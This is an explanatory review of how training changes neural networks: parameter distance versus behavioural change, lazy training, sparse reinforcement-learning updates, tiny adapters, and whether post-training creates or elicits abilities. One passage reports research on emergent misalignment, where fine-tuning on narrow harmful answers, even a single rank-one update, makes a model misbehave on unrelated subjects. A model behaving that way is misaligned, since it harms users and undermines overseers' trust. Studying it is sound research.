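- Rank describes the change in a single weight matrix. A change of rank one is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, and a change of rank r is the sum of r such products.
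- Change in outputs compares the probabilities that the two checkpoints give to the same answers.

The usual measure of change in outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over many prompts:

KL = Σ_y p₀(y) ln(p₀(y)/p₁(y))

Here p₀(y) and p₁(y) are the earlier and later probabilities of answer y. The divergence is zero if the probabilities have not changed, and 0.51 if the probabilities of two answers go from 50 per cent each to 90 and 10 per cent.

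The first three measures look only at the parameters, and they can disagree completely. Here are two ways to change a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns:

| Change | Distance | Share altered | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.001 to every entry | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Add 0.0316 to each entry on the diagonal | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

### Distant parameters can compute the same function

The two-weight network from earlier multiplies its input by a and then by b. With a = b = 1, it returns its input unchanged. It does the same with a = 100 and b = 0.01, although the two settings are about 99 apart. Moving from (1, 1) to (1, 0) covers a distance of only 1 but makes every output zero.

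The effect of a step also depends on where it starts. Lowering b by 0.01 changes the outputs by 1 per cent at (1, 1), but makes them all zero at (100, 0.01).

Larger networks have many such symmetries, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue by type of component. Many networks use neurons that output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes this as

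(w, b, a) → (αw, αb, a/α)

where w stands for the incoming weights, b for the bias and a for the outgoing weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the function either. A layer of only ten neurons has about 3.6 million equivalent orderings.

Attention heads have even more freedom to change their parameters without affecting the output. In the standard design, a head's attention pattern depends on the product of its query and key matrices, so a change to one matrix can cancel any invertible transformation of the other. If the queries and keys have 64 dimensions, that transformation has 4,096 adjustable numbers.

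Distance is therefore a poor way to compare networks trained from different random seeds, since they might have learned the same function with their neurons in a different order. Distance is more informative within a single run. In the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant. This quantity is 0 at (1, 1) and almost 10,000 at (100, 0.01), so this kind of training cannot go from one to the other. But weight decay and optimisers such as Adam do not preserve it, so real training can move the parameters partly in directions that have no effect on the outputs.

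### Lazy training and feature learning

A network can also learn a great deal while its parameters barely move. This is the "lazy" training that Kumar and colleagues used to explain the delay in grokking. In this regime, the network behaves almost exactly like a linear approximation around its starting parameters:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

In the "lazy" regime, the gradient of the network's output (not its loss) with respect to the parameters stays fixed at its initial value for a given input x, and its components serve as the network's features. In the feature-learning or "rich" regime, this gradient and the network's internal representations change along with the parameters.

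Small movements can be enough to change behaviour because there are so many parameters. If the output has a slope of 0.001 with respect to each of a million parameters, and each parameter moves by 0.001 in the helpful direction, the output changes by 1.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that laziness depends on the scale of the model's output and is not limited to very large networks. They multiplied a model's output by a constant α. If the output starts at zero, the distance the parameters move over a fixed training time shrinks in proportion to 1/α, and so does the error of the linear approximation.

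We can see why in a model with one parameter, w. Suppose the model's output is α(w² − 1), w starts at 1, and the correct output is 1.

| α | Final w | Distance moved | Change in the slope | Output at the w that the linear formula recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 0.414 | 41% | 1.25 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 1.0025 |

Both versions learn the right answer, but the first version's parameters move 83 times as far. The linear formula is off by 25 per cent for the first version and almost exact for the second.

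Besides α and the size of the starting weights, width matters. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, explain that very wide networks become lazy if the final-layer weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width, but learn features if they shrink in proportion to 1/width, because smaller final weights force the rest of the network to change more. According to *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), the relative size of the weights in different layers also matters, and there is a continuum between the lazy and feature-learning regimes.

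Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 200-neuron network that learns to imitate a three-neuron network. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the larger network's weights grew and clustered around the directions that the three-neuron network used. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

Lazy networks, whose parameters barely move during training, often generalise worse than networks that learn features. Chizat and colleagues found that image-recognition networks lost accuracy as they became lazier. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studies networks that judge whether two symbols are the same. Feature-learning networks developed pairs of parallel and opposing weights suited to the comparison, which lazy networks cannot develop. According to the paper's bound, a lazy network may need four times as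 many training symbols when the number of input dimensions doubles.

The distance the parameters move is therefore evidence about mechanism only when combined with other measurements. Chizat and colleagues call training lazy when the loss falls substantially but the slopes hardly change. Small parameter movement does not guarantee lazy training, because the slopes can change quickly where the function is strongly curved. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is often close to linear, which would help explain how small updates can have large effects.

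### Does reinforcement learning change only a few parameters?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares published models from before and after reinforcement learning. The training left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the parameters unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

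Reinforcement learning changed parameters in nearly all the weight matrices. The average rank of the changes was more than 99 per cent of the maximum, so they were more like the diagonal change in the table above than a low-rank update. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs, updating only the parameters that had changed the first time. Every parameter ended within 0.0001 of its value in the original run, and the new models did at least as well on the tests as the originals.

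The number of parameters that change seems to depend more on the type of training data than on the use of reinforcement learning. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on its own correct answers, about 91 per cent of its parameters stayed the same. A preference-training method left only about 7 per cent unchanged when it used answers unlike those the model would normally produce.

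However, the share of altered parameters depends heavily on how the computer stores them. These models use bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit number format. Near 0.01, its values are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight that should move by 0.00001 rounds back to where it was. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight of 0.00001 could double and still count as unchanged.

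*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted a parameter as unchanged if it moved by less than a tolerance that depends on the size of the weight. In the models it examined, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of the parameters unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate, where fewer changes were too small to store. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) repeated its training in a 32-bit format. The models performed identically, but their updates were no longer sparse at all.

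The claim that reinforcement learning leaves most parameters unchanged is therefore too strong, since many would have moved slightly if the number format had allowed it. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is harder to dismiss because it also appeared in Zhu and colleagues' recount.

Zhu and colleagues also found a pattern in which weights visibly change. They compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the weights changed in both runs of a pair averaged 55% to 60% of those changed in either, depending on the matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Two runs that change the same weights may still change them differently. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two models trained by reinforcement learning were nearly perpendicular at almost every layer, as unrelated updates would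 be.

### Training 13 numbers

Developers often avoid adjusting every weight during fine-tuning. With low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, they freeze each weight matrix W and train a low-rank matrix to add to it. Even the smallest ordinary version has about 3 million trained parameters for an 8-billion-parameter model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this number drastically with a method called TinyLoRA:

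W_new = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the two strongest patterns in the original matrix, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many matrices in the network can share.

Training only thirteen numbers can change billions of weights at once, but the change to each weight matrix has a rank of at most two. The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured were the opposite, sparse but nearly full-rank.

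Morris and colleagues used TinyLoRA with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, rose from 76 per cent to 91 per cent with 13 trained parameters and to 95 per cent with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120. The group suggests that supervised fine-tuning makes a model learn every detail of the example answers, relevant or not, whereas a reward identifies what matters for success.

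The gain of 15 points is partly a matter of test conditions. In a second set of experiments, with different training data and a different baseline, the untrained model already scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K and rose to only 91.8 with 13 trained numbers. The average over six mathematics benchmarks in these experiments is better evidence:

| Trained numbers | Average score | Share of the full gain |
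|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% |

The 13 numbers change how a pretrained model uses its billions of other parameters, but they do not contain a method for solving mathematics problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge. Whether such training ever adds an ability is a separate question. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family needed fewer trained numbers to approach the result of full fine-tuning. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, and hardly improved with fewer than five. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and all the tests were in mathematics, so the result may not carry over to other models or subjects.

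In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) later trained ten models and found that TinyLoRA kept most of the gain from full fine-tuning on the Qwen2.5 models, which supports the main result for Qwen2.5. They also replaced gradient steps with a search that tries values for the trained numbers, scores the resulting model and uses all the scores so far to choose the next values. With up to four trained numbers, the search generally matched or beat reinforcement learning by gradient steps. The search can jump from one setting to another, so these improvements don't require a long series of small adjustments.

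### A sudden turn in a rank-one update

The direction of an update can matter more than its length. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to change how high a robot carries objects, and compares updates of the same length to isolate the effect of direction.

A change in direction also accompanies one of the more worrying transitions in language models. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful answers can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced this effect with a single rank-one update:

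W_new = W + baᵀ

The vector a determines which inputs the update responds to and how strongly, and b is the direction in which the update pushes the layer's output. Turner and colleagues found that b turned sharply within a short part of training, around the time the length of the gradient peaked. They linked this turn to a rapid change in the model's behaviour.

Distance alone would not distinguish such a turn from ordinary growth. If b has a length of 1, it moves a distance of 1 whether it doubles in length without turning or turns by 60 degrees without growing. Doubling its length only doubles the strength of its effect, while turning it pushes the output in a different direction.

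Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, measured the transition in the model's answers instead. They tracked how much the distribution of answers changed during training, using a statistical measure that peaks when behaviour changes rapidly. A second language model rated the answers on qualities described in plain English, such as alignment with human values or wordiness, so they could estimate how much of the total change each quality accounted for.

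In one study, behaviour changed later in training than the peak in the gradient. The peak may still be a useful sign that something is happening, but it does not reliably show when behaviour changes.

### Which measures follow behaviour best?

Distance in parameter space is a poor measure of functional change, because the same distance can have no effect or a very large one. One remedy is to give more weight to the directions that affect the outputs most. For a small update Δθ,

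KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) describes as an approximate measure of how sensitive behaviour is to changes in the parameters. Moving along a symmetry contributes nothing to this quantity. But the approximation can fail for larger updates, so it is safer to compare the outputs directly.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well several measures predicted catastrophic forgetting. They trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained, where 1 is a perfect fit.

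| Measure | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Distance weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

In language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the small network on labels chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible. It then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the link between divergence and forgetting is more than a coincidence.

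More divergence doesn't always go with more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that the two rose together on one dataset, but that on another, more divergence often went with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. This is weak evidence against the rule, because there were only six results for each combination of model and task, but it is a reason not to assume the rule always holds.

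KL divergence can also mislead about new abilities, because it counts every change in the probabilities, whether or not the change matters. Suppose a model learns to answer a type of question that makes up one prompt in a thousand, and the probability of the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.99. This adds about 0.0045 to the average divergence. If the model instead goes from choosing equally between two synonyms to choosing one of them 60 per cent of the time on every prompt, the divergence is about 0.020, more than four times as large. A researcher would have to test the rare questions separately to detect the new ability.

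## Does later training create an ability or bring out one already there?

Training only 13 numbers improved the model's performance in mathematics, which suggests that much of its ability was already present in the parameters but ordinary prompts did not bring it out.

If an ability was latent, a jump in the score marks the point where the model began to use it. The ability may have formed much earlier, perhaps gradually, so a researcher who compares checkpoints from either side of the jump is looking for its origin in the wrong part of training. A developer who tests a model only with ordinary prompts might also conclude that it lacks an ability that users later bring out with a little extra training.

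### How to test for a latent capability

The most direct test is to let the model try many times. If a few answers in a thousand are correct, and they aren't lucky guesses, the model can already produce them. If every attempt fails, the success rate may still be above zero. After n independent failures, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n, so a model that fails 1,000 times could still have a success rate of one in 350.

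Better prompts can also reveal an ability. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave models that had only been pretrained a "harness" of simple instructions and software that accepted tool commands in looser formats. On BFCL, a benchmark of multi-step tasks that require software tools, eight models solved an average of 49 per cent of tasks at least once in 32 attempts with the harness, compared with 15 per cent without it. On another benchmark, ACEBench, the share was just under 90 per cent with or without it. The harness doesn't change the parameters, so the low BFCL score had understated what the models could do, though some of the gain may come from reading their output more leniently. Success with a prompt doesn't always show that the ability was already there, because worked examples may teach the model a method it lacked. If one prompt fails, a better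 one might still succeed.

If an ability appears after brief training on a few examples that could hardly have taught it, the model probably had most of it already. But it is hard to decide how little training is too little to teach an ability. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found mathematics problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. They trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then used reinforcement learning, and ran this cycle three times. The share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues conclude that the models learned new patterns of reasoning. But 60 solutions are so few that the training might instead have brought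 out patterns the models already had. Fine-tuning on examples that show the format of a solution but not the method would help to determine which explanation is right.

Researchers can also intervene on a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it runs. If the right output then appears with the parameters unchanged, the rest of the network could already produce it. But the intervention may supply part of the answer, as it can when researchers insert attention patterns that point directly at the right token. Researchers can check for this by applying the same intervention to earlier checkpoints, where it should fail if the ability has not yet formed.

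### Hidden capabilities in image models

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, ran this check on small diffusion models that drew coloured circles. They trained each model on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each kind. The prompt gave the colour and size as numbers. They then prompted the model for small blue circles, which it had never seen, and used a separate classifier to judge the results.

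At first, the models responded with something close to one of the training classes. Later, they could draw small blue circles, but when this happened depended on how the researchers asked:

| Method | When it began to work in five runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | After about 8,000 gradient steps in some runs, never in others |
| Adding or subtracting the components for "blue" and "small" inside the network | After about 6,000 steps in every run |
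| Exaggerating the colour in the prompt | After about 6,000 steps in every run |

The methods had little success before step 6,000, so the interventions alone did not produce the circle. In earlier checkpoints, Park and colleagues also replaced the module that translates prompts into internal representations with the one from a finished, successful model. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same training step as the interventions. The earlier models could evidently draw the new combination but had not learned to do so from an ordinary prompt.

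Someone who used only ordinary prompts would have detected the ability about 2,000 steps late in the successful runs and never in the others. Though it came earlier in training, the hidden ability also appeared suddenly, which Park and colleagues contrast with the gradual growth of circuits in grokking.

Unclear labels widened the gap between exaggerated and ordinary prompts. In a version of the experiment with triangles and circles, the researchers removed the word "red" from half of the prompts for red triangles, then asked the model for blue triangles. Exaggerated prompts worked perfectly after about 1,000 training steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

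The group found a similar pattern in photographs of faces. A model that had to combine "female" with "wearing a hat" never produced the combination from ordinary prompts in 2 million training steps, but interventions began to produce it at around step 500,000. The result is therefore not limited to coloured circles, though these are still small image models combining two simple features. It doesn't show that a language model that fails at a long proof has a hidden ability to write one.

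### Counting successes in many attempts

For language models, the dispute about latent abilities mostly concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. Cai and colleagues point out that if every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from the reward, because all the scores equal the average. This suggests that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes this view as the hypothesis that training mainly concentrates probability on outputs that are already plausible under the model. If so, improvement should eventually level off at a limit set by pretraining.

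Researchers test the idea with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and researchers average it over all the problems in a benchmark. Which of two models has the higher average can change as k grows. Suppose a base model, which has only had pretraining, solves each problem in 5 per cent of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves 60 per cent of the problems in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the rest. The trained model has the higher average at k = 1, but the base model does at k = 100.

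| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning is far more useful than the base model to someone who asks once, but it can solve fewer of the problems. If the training had added abilities without losing any, the trained model should stay ahead even when both models get many attempts at each problem.

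In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning with the models they started from. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. With a 32-billion-parameter model on the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the starting model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts per problem. In another run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

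Guessing is a serious problem at large k. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have about a 64 per cent chance of giving the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. They examined 25 school-level problems that the base model solved less than 5 per cent of the time, and found at least one soundly reasoned solution to 24 of them. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a guessed program would hardly ever pass all the tests.

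They also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, using perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. The trained model's answers looked like ones the base model would readily write. This is weak evidence that every step was already probable under the base model, because it comes from two problems and an average over a long answer can hide a single improbable but decisive step. If the base model gave one token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in a million, that token would raise the perplexity by only about 1.4 per cent.

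Yue and colleagues found a different pattern in distillation, where a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. The distilled model stayed well ahead of its base model even at large k, so the limit they found applied to the reinforcement learning they tested, not to all later training.

### Longer training and unfamiliar problems

One reply was that the reinforcement learning had been too short and the problems too familiar. *ProRL* (2025) reported that prolonged training let a 1.5-billion-parameter model solve puzzles that its starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on *ProRL*, retested two of the ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash?*.

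The retest compared the models question by question, mostly with more than 1,000 attempts at each. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Of the 48 new successes, 39 were outside mathematics. On three types of puzzle, the first ProRL model still led the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested. Its lead disappeared on a hard graph-colouring task, where it got 96 per cent right in one attempt and the starting model got 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent within 2,048 attempts.

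Some of these gains and losses are probably due to chance. A question with a success rate of one in 1,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of going unsolved in 1,000 attempts, so even two tests of the same model would give different results on some questions. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so 48 gains against 175 losses is good evidence of an overall loss. The AIME comparison is less informative because even guessing would solve almost all the problems in 8,192 attempts. With that many attempts, the starting model solved 93.3 per cent of the 2024 problems and the first ProRL model solved 83.3 per cent.

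In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark called DELTA to look for new abilities. One set of problems, based on the game Manufactoria, requires programs that sort robots by coloured patterns. The researchers invented the programming syntax, so the models could not have seen it in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each.

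Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. Giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed then improved the programs, but almost none were fully correct. After the reward was switched back to complete solutions only, the success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps and then suddenly climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

This is strong evidence that a suitable reward can take a model far beyond what sampling would reveal. It doesn't prove that the starting model had no chance of success, since 12,800 failures are compatible with an average success rate of about one in 4,300. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that rewards can teach behaviours the base model almost never produces, if they are frequent and correct enough. Partial credit matters because it lets a model learn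 from a group of failed answers, since a program that passes six tests out of ten gets more reward than one that passes two.

### Building new procedures from known parts

A model can also have every skill that a task requires without being able to combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a language model functions that transform strings of text. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions then taught it to handle new combinations, including chains of more than two. The skill also transferred to a different task whose basic operations the model already knew. Neither next-token training on the same data nor reinforcement learning on the functions one at a time had these effects. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the pass@k evidence against reinforcement learning creating new abilities holds only for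 tasks where the base model already does well.

In other experiments, reinforcement learning was less successful at teaching models to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found that it strengthened separate mathematical skills, but that models usually failed when a problem required two of them together. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve longer chains of algebra problems only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the models had all the separate skills.

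*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. The effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the model has the component skills and whether it ever produces a complete solution during training. In experiments with three small language models, some checkpoints performed every component skill reliably but never produced a complete solution, and reinforcement learning did not improve them. After supervised training on a modest number of examples of combining skills, reinforcement learning helped substantially.

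The starting model's training also affects whether reinforcement learning improves results when k, the number of attempts per problem, is large. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared a model that had learned the component skills with one that had memorised combined solutions. After identical reinforcement learning, the first model kept its advantage over its starting version as k grew, while the second had lost its advantage by 32 attempts.

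The best evidence that later training can create an ability comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a transformer from scratch on an invented grammar, so they knew everything it had seen and could check each step it wrote. For example, the rules might allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a". The model could then reduce "bae" to "bc", and "bc" to "a". Going straight from "bae" to "a" would be a shortcut, which the researchers called a macro. The pretraining data contained only single steps.

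The model then had to reduce long strings within 256 tokens and was rewarded only for the right final symbol. On the two hardest levels, a solution using only single steps was too long to fit. The pretrained model solved none of 32 such problems with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Macros began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. The model kept reusing the macros it had found, so the improvement did not come from lucky one-off shortcuts.

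Whether the model developed macros depended on its pretraining data. It never did so reliably when the data rarely showed one reduction directly after another, and making reductions more common helped only if they also came in chains. Pretraining had therefore taught the model more than a list of rules, but not the macros themselves.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment by training Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logical circuits. They tested it on four levels of increasing difficulty, with 40 problems per level. With 16 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at the four levels. The model before this training rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Every success used a macro. The trained model also used a shortcut on seven of nine suitable circuits, though it had never needed that shortcut in training.

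These experiments show that reinforcement learning can build a new procedure, but they are weaker evidence that it makes a new type of problem solvable. The problems were hard because the old procedure ran out of space, so the starting model might have solved some of them step by step with a longer limit.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) also found that a small language model learned new combinations, in puzzles where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The base model could write every arithmetic pattern the puzzles required, but it very rarely used the right one for a given puzzle. After reinforcement learning, it even used patterns that the researchers had left out of the training problems. Finding a correct-looking expression somewhere in a large sample of a model's outputs is therefore poor evidence that the model can apply it to the right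 problem.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Oh and colleagues compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks that require software tools. Post-training seemed likely to create new abilities on these tasks, because ordinary text contains few examples of a model calling tools and responding to the results. With a harness, however, the base models usually overtook the post-trained ones as the number of attempts grew. On a simulated shopping task, the base version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 took the lead after about three attempts. Within 128 attempts it solved over 85 per cent of the tasks, against 56 per cent for the post-trained version.

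Post-training made results more extreme. The share of shopping tasks that Gemma solved every time rose from zero to 26 per cent, while the share it never solved rose from 12.4 to 44 per cent. This is strong evidence that base models have more practical ability than single attempts suggest. The evidence about reinforcement learning is less conclusive, because developers did not fully disclose how they trained these models and post-training usually includes other methods. The researchers also turned off the post-trained models' extended reasoning for the main comparison.

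*KARL* (2026) reports the opposite result for agents that search for information. Reinforcement learning on the target task improved the agents' best score at every number of attempts tested, and they solved some problems they had previously failed to solve. General post-training and training on one type of task may therefore have different effects.

Current evidence suggests that later training does both. On familiar problems, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, often while making rarer ones less likely. It can also combine known steps into procedures that the starting model practically never used, provided that training rewards partial progress or the model sometimes reaches a complete solution by chance. The clearest examples of this come from invented tasks and small models, where researchers can rule out most other explanations. The main open question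 is how much each effect contributes to the strongest models.

### When is an ability "already there"?

A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens a probability above zero. If that counted as an ability, even an untrained model could write almost any proof. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) therefore ask what a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. They use "elicitation" for making behaviour the model can already produce within that budget more likely, and "creation" for expanding what it can produce within the budget.

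On this definition, whether an ability is within reach can depend on the training budget. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models on puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. Before reinforcement learning, they calculated the expected number of groups of attempts that would contain at least one successful switch. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch when about 10 such groups were expected, a 50% chance at 35, and a 90% chance at 80. When switching was very rare, no run learned it on the original budget. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs did, almost exactly as predicted.

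If the figure of 35 applied to language models that answer in groups of 16, a model with a success rate of 1 per cent would need about 3,800 attempts to have an even chance of learning, and one with a rate of one in a million would need about 35 million. These numbers are only illustrative, because the figure varies with the training method, but they show why the size of the success rate matters more than whether it is exactly zero.

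A useful threshold must also exceed the success rate of random guessing. For a six-digit code, random guessing succeeds once in a million attempts. For a correct 20-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, so one success in a million would be evidence of much relevant knowledge. To call an ability "already there", a researcher should therefore state the number of attempts allowed and show that successes are far more common than they would be without the skill.

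Raising a success rate from one in a million to one in two is an enormous practical change, but it need not create anything. Li and Liu describe an idealised form of reinforcement learning that only reweights the base model's answers:

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) e^(R(y)/β)

Here R(y) is the reward for answer y, and a smaller β lets the model move further from its old behaviour. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, lowering β to about 0.072 multiplies the odds of success by a million. The rise would look sudden, because the success rate rises from 10 to 90 per cent as 1/β goes from 11.6 to 16. The model would still produce the same correct answers as before, in the same proportions to each other.

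Training can also produce the same improvement by creating an ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, independently. It completes the task about once in a million attempts. To complete it half the time, it must get each step right about 97 per cent of the time. Another model might already have a method that works half the time but use it only once in 500,000 attempts. Its initial success rate is the same, but training can raise that rate to half just by making the model use the method every time.

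Pass@k cannot distinguish these two models, but a better prompt could. Telling a model to use the neglected method would immediately raise its success rate to one half, which is good evidence of a latent ability. The same instruction would do little for the model with 20 unreliable steps, which occasionally completes all of them but has no reliable procedure for a prompt to bring out. Training that makes the whole sequence reliable creates an ability in the practical sense, even though the model could already perform each step some of the time.

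## Can a coming change be predicted from quantities measured beforehand?

To forecast a model's abilities, a developer needs a quantity that changes predictably and can be measured early. Pretraining loss is the obvious candidate because scaling laws predict it well from small training runs. If every ability appeared at its own level of loss, a developer could calculate a planned model's loss and infer its abilities from that.

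### Abilities that begin at a certain loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found some support for this idea in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and the same basic design. In the three longest runs, they also tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens.

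On eight of 12 datasets, scores rose from the beginning as the loss fell. The other four were the exam benchmark MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Their scores then climbed gradually.

Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size and however much text they had trained on, so a small model trained for longer could match a larger one. This helps explain why thresholds in size or computation differ so much between families of models. For example, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU with less training computation. Du and colleagues attribute this to more training text and better filtering.

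The thresholds also remained when the group rescored the two exams with continuous measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The Brier score was already improving while the loss was still above 2.2, but this does not necessarily mean that the models knew more. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Its squared errors, summed over the four options, average 1.02. If it learns to give every option 0.25, the average falls to 0.75, although it is still guessing.

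The agreement on 2.2 is less striking than it seems, because two of the four datasets contain the same mathematics problems and the other two are both exams. The number also applies only to this corpus and tokenizer. Du and colleagues found similar curves for LLaMA, except that its 65-billion-parameter version did worse early in training than smaller versions with the same loss. They suspect that smoothing in the published graphs caused this.

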